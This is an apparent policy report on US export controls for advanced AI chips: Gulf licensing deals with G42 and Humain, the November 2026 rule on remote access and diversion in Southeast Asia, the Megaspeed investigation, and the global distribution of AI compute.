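The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large data centres, but since 2023 both have needed US licences for the best AI chips. Each government has negotiated with Washington mainly on behalf of one company. The UAE's is G42, an Abu Dhabi group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser. Saudi Arabia's is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and the oil company Aramco.

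### Why both countries needed licences

In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to Country Group D:4, an older list that was meant to stop the spread of missile technology and included both Gulf states. With AI chips, however, Washington's main fear was China. A Chinese company could have chips shipped on from the Gulf to China, or rent them where they were. Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that critics pointed in particular to G42's past ties with Huawei.

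G42 has since distanced itself from Chinese suppliers. According to an International Institute for Strategic Studies report cited by the German broadcaster DW, the UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023. But Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund and a major backer of G42, still has large investments in China, Alhurra reports in *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*.

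### From 500,000 promised chips to the first licences

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, Donald Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover ten square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build it, and OpenAI would be the main user of the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE.

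The two governments first discussed 100,000 chips a year for the UAE, but the figure rose to 500,000 a year until 2027, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*. G42 was to get a fifth, and most of the rest was to go to American companies' data centres in the country. If all 500,000 were Nvidia Blackwell chips, they would equal about 1.15 million H100s. That is more than Chinese companies owned in total at the end of 2025, and 23 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allocated to the UAE for three years.

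The licences came slowly, and the first, issued in autumn 2025, included no chips for G42. Microsoft, however, announced in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had licences for another 60,400, together about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

G42 and Humain got their first large approvals on 19 November 2025, while the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was visiting Washington. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, apparently for each company. Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the licence covered about 6% of its plan.

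| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Promised or planned | Up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain |
| Licensed | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no numerical limit for approved buyers since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 |
| Delivered | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s at Microsoft by November 2025; no public total for G42 | No public total |
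| Running | Nothing yet at the new campus in early December 2026; older data centres elsewhere | AMD systems since August 2026, number undisclosed |

### The UAE's new status in July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS took the UAE off the missile technology list and moved it to a group of favoured countries. No other Middle Eastern state has the same status, not even Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Saudi Arabia still needs licences.

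The change did not open the UAE's market to everyone. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who can receive AI chips there without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

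A private bank in Dubai that wants its own H100s still has to apply for a licence, or ask BIS to add it to the list. BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Eastland and King note that approved buyers face no cap on the number of chips.

To keep their status after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply again. According to the Chinese financial news report *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (Eastmoney, 2026), to secure advanced AI chips, G42 was in early talks in September 2026 about bringing in an American company as majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States. It had not made a final decision.

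### Power, buildings and money after permission

By December 2026, G42 had legal access to more chips than it had room to install. Workers had finished the campus's first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of computing capacity, and were starting to test the equipment, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the developer was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

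In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity for about 27,000 GPUs, or about 3,100 watts each. At that rate, the campus's first 200 megawatts would power about 64,000 chips, about an eighth of the reported allowance for one year. All 500,000 chips would need more than 1.5 gigawatts.

The UAE also has less spare energy than it is reputed to have. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE would have to build power stations as well as data centres.

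Saudi Arabia is further behind and still depends on licences, but its grid and finances also limit it. In November 2026, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Up to $293 million of that is for GPUs using about 25 megawatts. The other $373 million will pay for substations and power lines that could eventually serve a gigawatt.

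Twenty-five megawatts would run about 8,000 GPUs at 3,100 watts each, so the loan works out at roughly $36,000 a chip. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Humain's plan would cost about $22 billion, and they would need 1.9 gigawatts. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* gives the same figure of 1.9 gigawatts as Humain's target for 2030. Humain, a Saudi state company, is raising the money in stages and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026.

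TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that systems in Saudi Arabia with AMD's MI355X chip were serving Humain's customers by the end of August. Humain planned to start installing the 27,000 Nvidia GPUs in the last quarter of 2026, with Vera Rubin systems to follow in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

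### What the Gulf states gave in return

The UAE promised to match its spending on AI infrastructure at home with investment in the United States, reportedly dollar for dollar. It reaffirmed that promise when it received its new status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). If G42 bought 35,000 chips at $40,000 each, for a total of $1.4 billion, the UAE would have to invest at least another $1.4 billion in American data centres.

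The UAE owns what it buys through matching investment and can earn a return on it, so the requirement is not a tax. A fund such as MGX, which raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026, would probably have put much of that money into the United States anyway. Matching therefore costs a country with large savings less than it appears to, but a country that has to borrow would need twice as much credit for the same number of chips at home.

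American companies also get most of the compute. The 2025 agreement reserved the campus for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and G42's reported share of the chips was only a fifth. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of Humain's 84 megawatts are for one unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That leaves 34 megawatts, or about 11,000 GPUs, for everyone else. Each country will therefore control less compute than the headline totals, although local companies can rent some of the American share.

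China might benefit from the chips by obtaining them through the UAE or by renting them there, so the UAE agreed to prevent anyone from shipping them onwards and to check the identity of customers who rent them. These terms were stricter than those most host countries faced, because US law in 2025 generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Humain's licence also came with security and reporting requirements. According to Alhurra, the deals were also meant to bar equipment from Huawei and other Chinese AI companies.

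The UAE also gave support in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, and BIS cited that support as a reason for easing the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that Emirati officials took their request for chips directly to the White House after the war began.

### War damage and the redesign of the campus

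Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March 2026, drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles, according to *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. In September, Amazon was still advising customers to avoid the affected parts of its network.

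In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a target, with a map showing the site next to an air base that American aircraft use. By September, planners were redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites across the country, some of them underground and with air defences, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

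Walls and blast protection add about 5–7% to the cost of a data centre, according to a company that sells such protection. On a $30 billion project that is $1.5–2.1 billion, not including tunnels or air defences. Splitting the campus into smaller sites would also make it less suitable for training leading models, but the sites could still run finished models for users across the region, which was the campus's original purpose.

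The Middle East Institute argues that the attacks did not deter investors. It counts 8–10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The developer of the Abu Dhabi campus said in September that customer demand had not slowed, and it completed the first two buildings roughly on schedule.

However, plans are weaker evidence than long-term contracts. Fattah and colleagues report that some international investors were waiting, and that OpenAI had pulled back from other foreign Stargate projects. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Amazon is still expanding in Saudi Arabia, but it has announced only up to 50 megawatts there by 2028, far less than the gigawatts Humain wants to build.

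### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025, two months after the Abu Dhabi announcement. Under the program, groups of companies can propose packages of American AI technology for particular countries or regions. Each package must include chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for areas such as health care or farming.

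The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, together with other departments. The government can then support them with loans, loan guarantees, insurance against political risk, and diplomacy. The packages still have to comply with export controls, so a country that needs a licence for Nvidia chips still needs one when it orders a full package.

Under the programme, the US government can help a foreign buyer pay for chips, whereas the UAE promised to invest in the United States in return for them. The programme could therefore be more useful to a country short of money than to the UAE. The American bid for Egypt's government data centres takes a similar approach.

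A package is convenient for a government with few engineers, because the parts should work together. But it ties the country to American suppliers at every level, from the chip to the application. A ministry that wants only the chips, to run an open-weight Chinese model, might do better with an ordinary purchase.

### The case for and against negotiated access

Supporters argue that access to American chips gives Gulf governments a reason to choose American technology over Chinese. Mike Sexton of the Washington think tank Third Way told Alhurra that the partnerships encourage these governments to turn down deals with Chinese companies. G42 supports this argument, because it gave up its Chinese suppliers to get American chips. Huawei has no known sales of AI chips in the Gulf, but this is weaker evidence because it had only a few thousand to offer.

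Revenue is a less convincing argument while chips are scarce. At $40,000 each, 500,000 chips a year would bring Nvidia $20 billion, or about 5% of its data centre revenue at its late-2026 rate, but Nvidia could probably sell most of those chips to other buyers. Gulf money may matter more to AI developers, since state-backed funds from the region are major investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Their investments also give the Gulf states some influence over the companies whose technology they want.

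Critics doubt that the UAE can keep the chips away from China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy under Trump and Biden, called the July rule "a backdoor for China" and warned that it would worsen the chip shortage in the United States. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that helping in a war does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure.

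The worry about the shortage seems exaggerated. Even 500,000 Blackwell chips a year would be only about 3.5% of the compute that vendors were likely to add worldwide in 2026, and American companies would use most of them. The security objection is stronger. Inspectors can count chips in a large data centre, but they have much more trouble telling whether a customer renting compute is acting for someone else. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, and its restrictions on dangerous users still apply. But because BIS dropped individual licences, it can no longer check each large shipment to G42 in advance.

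Another objection is that the deals give autocratic governments powerful technology. BIS restricted chips for China in 2022 partly because of government surveillance. The July 2026 rule lets the UAE's own agencies and armed forces buy unlimited AI chips without a licence, and BIS attached no conditions about domestic surveillance. Reserving most of the campus for American companies does little to limit surveillance, because a government could do a lot of it with a small fraction of the chips.

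Negotiated access also makes it hard to tell why a country got its chips. MGX used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the export rule, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest. A published rule with the same criteria for every country would make such suspicions less likely.

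The governments can renegotiate these agreements. In November 2026, members of Congress were trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts after Huang's resignation, but to pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals.

Few poorer countries could offer the same terms. A government that spent $250 million on 10,000 H100s would need another $250 million for matching investments, and it would have no $49 billion fund or air bases to bargain with. Most poorer countries can buy American chips without a licence, so they don't need such a deal for now. The worldwide permit system that the Trump administration drafted and withdrew in early 2026 would have changed that for the largest purchases.

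## Malaysia and Singapore: data centre hubs and the November 2026 rule

Data centres in Singapore and Malaysia rent computing power to customers from all over Asia, including Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips themselves. Companies based in the two countries could buy those chips without a US licence until 19 November 2026, when a rule requiring one took effect. The rule also requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies, wherever the chips are.

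### From Singapore to Johor

Singapore has the banks, undersea cables and regional head offices that attract data centres, but it is short of land and imports nearly all its fuel. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has allowed only limited additions since 2022. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, describes the result as a division of labour in which Singapore limits capacity and concentrates on higher-value services, while Malaysia takes the demand that Singapore turns away.

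Much of that demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. By July 2025, Johor had more than 480 megawatts of working data centre capacity, about half as much as Singapore, according to *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025) by the market research firm DC Byte. DC Byte attributes the growth since 2021 to plentiful land and power, government support and demand from hyperscalers.

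Johor's project pipeline came to as much as 5.7 gigawatts, which would power almost 3 million AI chips at 2,000 watts each. But developers often announce more than they build, and many data centres hold mostly ordinary servers.

Neighbouring countries also want data centres. A February report in Malay Mail (2026) describes a rush to Thailand, where operators have difficulty getting power to their preferred sites, and strong interest in Vietnam, where permits are the obstacle. The Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, has a special economic zone but few working data centres so far.

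Many companies also do their purchasing through Singapore. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue, or $23.7 billion, to customers billed in Singapore. But shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue, so about $21 billion worth of products went elsewhere. Most of this is ordinary business, since multinationals like to centralise invoicing, but it makes a Singapore address on a sales record poor evidence of where the chips are.

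### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

A Chinese company could not avoid the export controls by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia, because BIS's 2023 rule covered companies with a Chinese parent anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved this licence requirement to a different part of the regulations, and that exporters asked whether the requirement still applied when BIS stopped enforcing that rule. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

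Renting was legal because BIS did not treat it as an export. A Malaysian company could buy H100s without a licence, install them in Johor and rent them to a company in Beijing, whose engineers used them over the internet. BIS took this position on renting in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. It took a similar view of foreign access to software on an American server, as long as the user could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

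The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding data to train an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. At eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for the final training run of its V3 model.

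Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's compute. They also rent chips abroad, but nobody has published a reliable count of those chips.

Some of the older rentals may still end in legal disputes. In its November notice, BIS made claims about the legal status of past deployments for Chinese customers that Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

### Megaspeed

In the best-known case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

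If the $7.5 billion covered only chips, at $25,000 to $40,000 each, it would have bought between 190,000 and 300,000 of them. That is a large alleged quantity compared with what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, which was the equivalent of about a million H100s. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese customers was generally allowed.

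The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected Megaspeed's premises, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The statement announced no charges against the company.

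Three governments in Southeast Asia have made their own inquiries:

- Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).
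- Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether anyone re-exported chips that Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, brought into the country. The ministry said it had never cleared either company, according to Reuters' *Malaysia says it is investigating if any chips linked to SpeedMatrix were* (2026).
- Indonesian officials raided the office of a Megaspeed subsidiary after a request from the FBI. Ang reports that they found unused server racks with the GPUs missing, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

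Empty racks are evidence that the chips were not where they should have been, but they do not show that the chips reached China.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Chips could be diverted from Southeast Asia to China, and Chinese companies could use chips that stayed in the region. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) responds to these two problems with separate licence requirements. The text uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout, as an executive order requires.

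The requirement aimed at rentals applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Some press accounts got this wrong. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, places the data centres themselves in arms-embargoed countries.

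Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's B200s, which would fill fewer than five racks. With 760 H100s, a Chinese company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. A run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest Claude models of 2026, would take more than ten years on the same chips. The threshold is therefore high enough for university groups and small businesses but too low for a company that wants to train a leading model.

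An operator cannot get around the threshold by splitting one cluster between several buildings. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system, even over long distances. Twenty unconnected sites with 700 H100s each would apparently stay below the threshold. They would be useless for one large training run but could handle queries from many users.

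The requirement also applies after the chips are sold. If an operator buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change. The rule still covers American chips when they are built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less serious for one that already has enough chips.

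BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. This is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems.

The requirement aimed at smuggling covers five countries that BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Advanced chips now need a licence to go there even if no Chinese company will use them. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

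The table shows how the two requirements combine. The middle column ignores the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

| Purchase | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company buys H100s for its data centre in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian company buys 500 H100s for its own use | No licence | Licence |
| Microsoft buys H100s to serve Malaysian customers from Malaysia | No licence | No licence, but the seller must report the sale |
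| Microsoft buys H100s for Malaysia and will rent 1,000 to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence |
| A Polish company buys H100s and will rent 1,000 to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence |
| A Polish company buys H100s and will rent 500 to a Chinese company | No licence | No licence |

A Malaysian cloud company must now wait for a licence to buy the same chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without one. The country can still get plenty of compute as long as American companies own it, and Malaysian banks and universities can rent that compute without a licence.

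### Why Brazil is on the list

Unlike Brazil, the other four countries are neighbours on the main shipping routes to China, and three of them have come up in the Megaspeed inquiries. BIS gives the same general reason for all five, an unacceptable risk of diversion.

Chinese investment may have contributed to Brazil's licence requirement. In 2025, TikTok, which ByteDance owned outside the United States, announced a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. But the rule on rentals would cover such a project in any country, except for the computing used for TikTok's recommendations, so Chinese investment does not fully explain why a Brazilian hospital would need a licence for its own chips.

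Brazil's inclusion also means that other governments in Latin America, and those in Africa, have to consider that a surge of Chinese-linked orders could put their countries on the list. They could have treated the rule as a regional matter if the list had covered only Singapore's neighbours.

### How many countries need a licence

The November rule restored the licence requirements that BIS set in 2023 for countries on three official lists: the list of arms-embargoed countries, an older national security list of mostly former Soviet and communist states, and the list meant to stop the spread of missile technology. Many countries are on more than one list. About 50 countries, including the five new ones, now need a US licence for chips such as the H100.

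The shares in the table are rough calculations from 2025 population and GDP figures at market exchange rates.

| Group | Countries | Share of world population | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-embargoed countries | 23 | 27% | 20% |
| Others on the older lists, such as Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Egypt and Pakistan | 22 | 9% | 4% |
| Added in November 2026 | 5 | 7% | 5% |
| **Licence needed** | **50** | **43%** | **29%** |
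| **No licence needed** | **about 140** | **53%** | **45%** |
| United States | 1 | 4% | 26% |

A few countries are hard to classify. Cyprus and Israel are on the restricted lists, but the 2023 rule exempted them because they were also on a list of American partners. The table classifies them on the assumption that this exemption still applies. The United Arab Emirates appears as needing a licence because only its government and certain named companies are exempt. Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China.

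In most countries, American law does not limit how many chips a local company can buy for its own use. About 140 countries need no licence, including all of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico and most of Africa. China accounts for more than half of the restricted group's GDP. The other 49 restricted countries have about a quarter of the world's people but around 12% of its GDP. Many of them therefore could not afford a large cluster even if they needed no licence.

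Buyers in countries that need a licence may still get one. BIS normally turns down applications to sell the best chips to China, but Saudi Arabia's state company Humain got permission for up to 35,000 of them in 2025. It is too early to tell how freely BIS will approve sales to Malaysia or Brazil.

### Responses from governments and business

The four Southeast Asian governments have so far been conciliatory. Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. It is going through the details with American officials and asking companies how the rule affects them. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country had been prepared for the rule and would examine data centre companies more closely because it did not want to be a transshipment point. Indonesia is reviewing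 the rule and has asked its industry about the effect on investment.

Malaysia has the most to lose and was already under pressure. In April 2025 its police began investigating American allegations about diverted chips, according to the home minister in AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026). That July the government began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. On the day the US rule took effect, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). Washington is also helping to pay for the American half of Malaysia's planned national AI system, which gives Malaysia another reason to stay on good terms with the US.

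BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system, or penalties for individual companies. Malaysia and Thailand export a great deal to the United States, so import restrictions could do them far more harm than a shortage of chips.

China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

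The clearest sign of lost business comes from Malaysian bank executives, who said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stopped by 13 November, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. BIS had not yet published the rule, so the banks were reacting to the Megaspeed reports and to what they expected Washington to do. Some of those deals may have resumed once lenders saw that American-owned data centres were exempt.

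A lender has good reason to hesitate when the borrower is a local company. Suppose a developer borrows $500 million at 8% to build a data centre, and the licence for the chips takes six months longer than planned. The delay adds $20 million in interest before any customer pays, and if BIS refuses the licence, the developer cannot buy the chips the building was designed for.

Operators have been cautious in public. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the 12 million TPP threshold and how BIS adds up linked sites among the main issues for companies to raise.

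Nvidia's own quota for its foreign cloud partners was also displacing Chinese tenants, and the chips they gave up may partly explain the drop in long-term rental prices in late November.

### Doubts about enforcement

BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but a Chinese company can rent computing power through a Singapore start-up whose shareholders are hard to trace, or through several intermediaries. The data centre operator also earns more if it does not check its customers closely. A requirement that depends on "knowledge" works best with large companies that have compliance departments and a lot to lose.

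The threshold is also small compared with the hubs it is meant to regulate, since 760 H100s would use only about 0.3% of Johor's working capacity in mid-2025. An inspector would need the operator's customer records to find those chips.

Compliance with the exemption for recommender systems is also hard to check, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. The operator could look for differences in how the chips exchange data, but many customers pay for privacy and encrypt their work. Unless BIS requires such monitoring, it will rely largely on what tenants declare.

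It is also unclear who will run the system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to process the licences, including a possible rush of applications before the February deadline.

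Even imperfect enforcement can deter violations. The Justice Department has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since Trump returned to office, and a cloud company that gets caught could lose its supply of Nvidia chips, which would probably put it out of business. Large Chinese developers want tens of thousands of chips in one place under multi-year contracts. That is much harder to hide than a few racks, and few lenders would finance a data centre if serving its main tenant might be illegal.

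The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a data centre in the United States. American authorities can, though, inspect such a site and cut off its customers without asking another government.

### Checking where chips are

One proposal for catching smugglers is to have the chips report their location. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

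Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres from that server. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. One slow reply doesn't show that the chip has been moved, because the network may be congested, but a chip that never replies quickly is worth inspecting in person.

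Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check for export-controlled chips. Like the GAIN AI Act, it will have to be reintroduced if the current Congress does not pass it. Nvidia has developed software that can show where its chips are, but customers choose whether to install it.

Nvidia has opposed compulsory tracking and remote shut-off features, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that sends data to an American server. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that its H20 chip had such features, which the company denied. If Huawei had enough chips to sell, it could use the same worry to attract buyers.

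In Indonesia, location checks could have shown within days that the chips were not in their racks. They would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting chips in Johor, because those chips are where they are supposed to be.

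## The European Union, India and African countries: few legal limits, unequal means

Companies in the EU, India and most of Africa can buy American AI chips without a US licence. Yet countries outside the United States and China have together received only about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022. Export law explains little of this low share. Most of these countries are short of money or electricity, and some also have too few customers to use a large cluster fully.

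### Where AI compute is

Researchers at Oxford University have twice counted the places where cloud customers can rent AI chips. For the first count, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins searched the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres in one area) that these providers had as of October 2023, and noted which of five Nvidia chips each one offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions had GPUs.

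Seventeen countries, including the United States, China, India and six EU members, had A100s or H100s, the chips developers then used for training. Another 13, among them Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa, had only the V100, a 2017 chip that is too slow for training large models but can still run finished ones. The rest of the world had no GPUs in these providers' clouds.

| October 2023 | Cloud regions | With any of the five GPUs | With A100s |
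|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 |
| China (mainland) | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| EU | 29 | 9 | 8 |
| India | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| South Africa | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rest of Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 48 |

The EU row adds up the figures for individual member states, which come to slightly less than the total printed in the paper.

Export controls can explain why China had older chips, but not why South Africa did. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, some of whom cited demand as a reason. Few cloud customers train large models, so a provider gains more from one very large cluster than from many small ones. A developer in Nairobi can send a training job to Virginia with little loss of speed. A voice assistant works better when the chips are near the user, which may be why the older chips were spread more evenly.

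In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the exercise with nine providers that cover about 70% of the market. They found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries; 24 had hardware suitable for training, and nine had only inference chips. South Africa was still the only African country on the list, and Brazil the only South American one.

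The 2025 census found 27 AI-equipped regions in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. The EU has the most regions but is not believed to have more AI compute than the United States. The census counts a region with a hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, and providers keep their chip numbers secret. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which adopts the Oxford method, acknowledges this limitation.

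The censuses also leave out private clusters and government machines. Finland had no GPU region in 2023, although LUMI, a public supercomputer in Kajaani, had 11,912 AMD GPUs.

Power capacity gives a better idea of quantity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the capacity of identifiable AI data centres at 13.8 gigawatts in 2024. The United States had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%, and the ten largest national markets together had 93%. All other countries combined had a little under 1 gigawatt, less than the planned first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. China's true capacity may be higher, since many Chinese sites are hard to identify. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound for that reason.

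Epoch AI's newer customs-based estimate of 72% for the United States measures something different but points the same way.

Income explains much of the rest of the pattern. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025. The United States has 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a low-income one. Most of those servers have no AI chips, but a country without ordinary data centres will find it harder to build data centres for AI.

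### Who runs the data centres

A data centre inside a country's borders may still be subject to a foreign government's laws. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can demand data from an American company wherever the company stores it. Of the 132 AI-equipped cloud regions in the 2025 census, American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Even if all six regions run by European companies were among the EU's 27, American or Chinese companies would have run the other 21.

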